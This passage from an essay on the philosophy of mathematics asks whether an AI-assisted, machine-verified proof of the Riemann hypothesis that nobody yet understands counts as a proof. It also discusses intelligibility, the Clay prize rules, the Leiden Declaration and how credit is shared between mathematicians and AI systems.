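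The best reply is that the Standard View is about correctness, and a correct proof may or may not have other virtues. Avigad defends the Standard View and also writes in *Mathematical Understanding* that "ultimately, we look to mathematics for understanding". Weatherall and Wolfson anticipate this reply and answer that the Standard View would then mean only that correct proofs can be formalised, and would not explain how mathematicians come to be justified.

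The reply is stronger than they allow, because they concede that an argument which fits no formal system is plausibly not a proof, and that a satisfactory justification ultimately needs a correct argument. Poincaré's example also depends on correctness, since the false claim became so fruitful once he had discovered it was false. They do show that a collection of correct proofs may be worth very little, but the Riemann code could have little value and still be a proof.

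They also underrate what such a proof can contribute. In a footnote, they say that an AI-generated proof would have "no value at all" except to the extent that it prompts other mathematicians to engage with it. But the proof of GRH made many conditional theorems unconditional before anyone had understood it. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves mention that merely knowing a theorem can help in proving others.

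### Must a proof be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede treat intelligibility as more central to what a proof is. They observe that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Proofs were *intelligible*, so mathematicians could follow them, and *shareable*, so they could pass the ideas on to one another. Any competent reader could therefore check a proof without relying on anybody's word. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the growing number of formal proofs, which can give certainty without being intelligible, may lead mathematicians "to articulate a new ideal for mathematical proofs".

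The magazine that published their article describes this as a "radical new definition" of proof, and adds that a proof must give people insight. Whether this is a definition or an ideal matters, because the Riemann code could fall well short of an ideal proof and still be a proof, but it is not a proof if it fails the definition.

The definition fits nearly all past proofs in textbooks and journals, but it fits less well with what mathematicians have said about proof. Hilbert's definition, which Nesterov quotes, mentions axioms and rules but not readers. Mathematicians have also accepted computer-assisted proofs since the four-colour theorem, although no person can follow the computer's part.

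In an online forum for Lean users, Meiburg and Chow (2025) discussed a proposal that was nearly the reverse of De Toffoli and Duede's. It would have counted AI-written text as a proof only after a proof assistant had certified it. Timothy Chow asked whether decades of computer-assisted proofs would then stop being proofs. Alex Meiburg replied that the rule covered only artificially generated text, so the output of older mathematical software could still qualify. Anyone who requires proofs to be intelligible must also answer Chow's question, either by excluding the older computer-assisted proofs or by explaining why they are different.

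The way people used the word "proof" after the Riemann announcement also suggests that the definition doesn't describe what they mean by it. Landymore reports that the Lean and Mathlib organisations said they had "full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct". Even the Clay Mathematics Institute, which is waiting for people to understand the argument, wrote that someone had found "a proof".

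Mathematicians could decide to change what "proof" means, as they have before. Early nineteenth-century readers accepted arguments about limits and continuity that would be rejected today. But mathematicians tightened those standards because the old ones let errors through. A rule that excluded the Riemann code, by contrast, would exclude an argument in which several independent programs had found no error.

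It is also unclear who has to understand the proof. If a person only needs to be able to follow the argument in principle, the Riemann code qualifies, since someone could read it in about 93 years. If someone must actually have followed it, the same code could become a proof later without any change to its text. If one person must have followed all of it, the classification of finite simple groups may not have had a proof until Axiom's system formalised it, and perhaps not even then.

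A defender could say that a *community* must be able to follow the proof, with different people mastering different parts. This fits how mathematicians work, and it lets the classification of finite simple groups count as proved. But whether a derivation is a proof would still depend on when you ask, which is natural for a word like "understood" but odd for "proof". Distinguishing formal proofs from written ones avoids this problem. If a computer checked a derivation of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could follow, the hypothesis would have a formal proof, and people would still be working on a written one. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that the formal proof exists without giving up anything they want for mathematics.

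### Proofs that teach very little

A readable proof may still teach its readers little. Klowden and Tao worry about what they call "odorless" proofs, which look like good human writing and may pass formal checks, yet give readers much less insight than they expected. A person who writes a proof usually conveys why the problem is interesting, what the obstacles were and which step overcame them. Training an AI system only for formal correctness does not reward it for including these things, and nobody can check them automatically.

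A well-known kind of computer-generated proof shows how this can happen. Chow mentions Shalosh B. Ekhad, the name under which Doron Zeilberger's computer appears as a co-author. Zeilberger and Herbert Wilf developed a method by which a program can prove many identities about sums. Take the theorem that

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n) = 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the style of their method, set F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ and G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹. A short calculation shows that

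F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

When we add this up over all k, the terms on the right cancel, so the sum of F(n, k) is the same for every n. It is 1 when n = 0, so it is always 1, which is the theorem.

A student can follow every line of the computer's argument and repeat it to someone else, but will probably wonder where G came from. The usual proof is that a set of n things has 2ⁿ subsets, because each thing is either in or out, and the left-hand side counts the same subsets by size. Both arguments are intelligible and shareable, in that they are easy to check and pass on. If a proof must also provide insight, the computer's argument might not count as one, and neither would many proofs that people have written by hand.

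Klowden and Tao had limited evidence about AI. They cite AlphaProof's solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Lean accepted although they contained redundant or inexplicable steps. In March 2026, when they were writing, they thought deep conjectures were still beyond a fully autonomous system. The results of that autumn made this judgement out of date, but they also made Klowden and Tao's worry more pressing. The two had predicted a flood of papers that would be correct and new but would not build anyone's intuition.

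The worry does not apply to every AI proof. After an AI system disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, mathematicians soon rewrote the argument, and Will Sawin extended it. They learned something useful from a machine's proof, which suggests that odourless proofs result from how people train and prompt these systems and could become less common.

### A readable draft with reported problems

Unlike Alpöge's proof, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of GRH is written in ordinary mathematical prose. Readers using AI reported problems in the draft within hours. Landymore reports that the work took more than a decade, and according to Torres, Ravi Vakil released the draft a year earlier than planned.

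A reported problem may be a slip, a gap the author can fill, or a fatal error. Voevodsky repaired a false lemma, and Masullo may be able to do something similar. Until experts settle the matter, the draft gives nobody good grounds for believing GRH. People can understand it well enough to find fault with it, which is a real advantage of written proofs, but readability doesn't make a proof correct.

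Alpöge's code therefore settles whether GRH is true but so far explains little, while Masullo's draft offers an explanation that may be wrong. Since GRH is true, nobody can expose an error in the draft by finding a counterexample to its conclusion. Readers have to examine the argument itself, or someone has to formalise it faithfully. If the argument is wrong, it could still contain useful ideas, as Weatherall and Wolfson would point out.

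### What the Clay Institute and the Leiden Declaration require

Institutions can avoid defining "proof" by setting conditions for what they award or publish. Under the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022), a solution can win one of the institute's million-dollar prizes only if it has appeared in a "qualifying outlet", at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. The institute alone decides whether they have, and it does not have to explain its decision. It also refuses direct submissions, according to its website.

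Alpöge has released code and a four-page note but no paper, so the two-year wait for the prize has probably not begun. If a suitable paper came out in June 2027, the institute could not award the prize before June 2029.

The rule about acceptance can be read in two ways. Most experts accepted within days that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a reader could argue that the proof has already met this condition. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, suggests a stricter reading, because it says the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". In the statement, the institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and looks forward to "rigorous human understanding" of the hypothesis, but announces no decision about the prize.

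The institute has good reason to read its rules this way. It set up the prizes partly to encourage the new structures and methods that are usually needed to solve hard problems, and it cannot tell whether a proof contains any until someone has understood it. A two-year wait does little harm, because nobody needs the prize committee's verdict to use the theorem. But the word "understanding" does not appear in the three conditions, which the institute wrote when it was hard to imagine mathematicians widely accepting a proof that nobody understood.

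Mathematicians had already tried to set broader standards in June 2026, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). The declaration describes proof as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a result is true. It recommends that authors disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for correctness and try to credit the earlier work behind a result. It also says that mathematical organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce. The International Mathematical Union, the Mathlib Initiative and an institute that Avigad directs endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

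By these standards the Riemann announcement did well on verification and badly on explanation. Anyone could obtain the code and check it, and Alpöge said openly how much Claude had done. But the result appeared on a website without peer review or a full description of its main argument, and the declaration specifically objects to announcements that reach the public before mathematicians have evaluated them. The declaration, finished in May 2026, may have underestimated how fast evaluation could become. Six months later, volunteers checked the correctness of a 17-million-line proof in about a day. Peer review is still needed for what those volunteers did not check, such as whether the argument is new and whose ideas it uses.

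### Who deserves credit for what?

The Leiden Declaration states that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. The case is clearest for responsibility, since an AI system cannot answer for a mistake or lose its reputation over one. It is less clear for credit, and Klowden and Tao point out that whoever is responsible for errors may not be whoever deserves credit for insights. Zeilberger has long named his computer as a co-author, and readers can learn from this that it did the calculations without supposing that it can answer for mistakes.

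*Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work on the Riemann proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that he had seen together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right analogue of that setting. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So Alpöge can claim the choice of problem and the initial strategy, but much less of the final argument. Other people supplied the number theory the argument uses, the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, and the kernels. Neither Alpöge nor Claude has yet explained the first stage of the proof to human readers, and doing so would be a further contribution.

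OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raises the question more sharply. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as experts in the subject. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize. The Clay rules let the institute recognise earlier work that a solution crucially depends on, and recommend that the people who did that work share the award. theHigherGeometer credited the research programme of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with leading to the result, and imagined the whole prize going to them.

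Disputes of this kind are older than AI. Grigori Perelman turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, objecting that Richard Hamilton, whose work had been essential to the proof, would not share it. Nobody doubted that Perelman had a proof. AI makes such disputes more common and harder to settle, because a model may draw on thousands of papers without showing which ones mattered. Klowden and Tao doubt that ordinary citations are adequate for so many hidden contributors.

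Mathematicians who have not yet built a reputation have the most at stake. Klowden and Tao cite a comparison between professional credibility and money, in which mathematicians earn credibility by proving hard theorems and can then spend it on conjectures and speculation. If machines prove hard theorems easily, young mathematicians lose the usual way to earn credibility, a problem Bessis also describes.

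The Leiden Declaration warns that AI's threats to mathematics often affect students and early-career mathematicians most. For example, AI could disrupt how the field hires, funds and recognises people, which would disadvantage anyone who lacks access to the tools or objects to the values of the companies that control them.

The declaration gives no figures to support this, and it predates OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede, writing after both, report that aspiring mathematicians are particularly concerned that the field may no longer need people. This worry is more about jobs than credit, but the two are connected because mathematicians have long given jobs to those who get the credit for hard theorems.

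Deciding whether the Riemann code counts as a proof would do little to help these people. A postdoc who spends two years working out why theta lifts can stand in for repeated zeros will not be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis under any definition of proof. The postdoc's job prospects will depend on whether a hiring committee counts the explanation as a major result.
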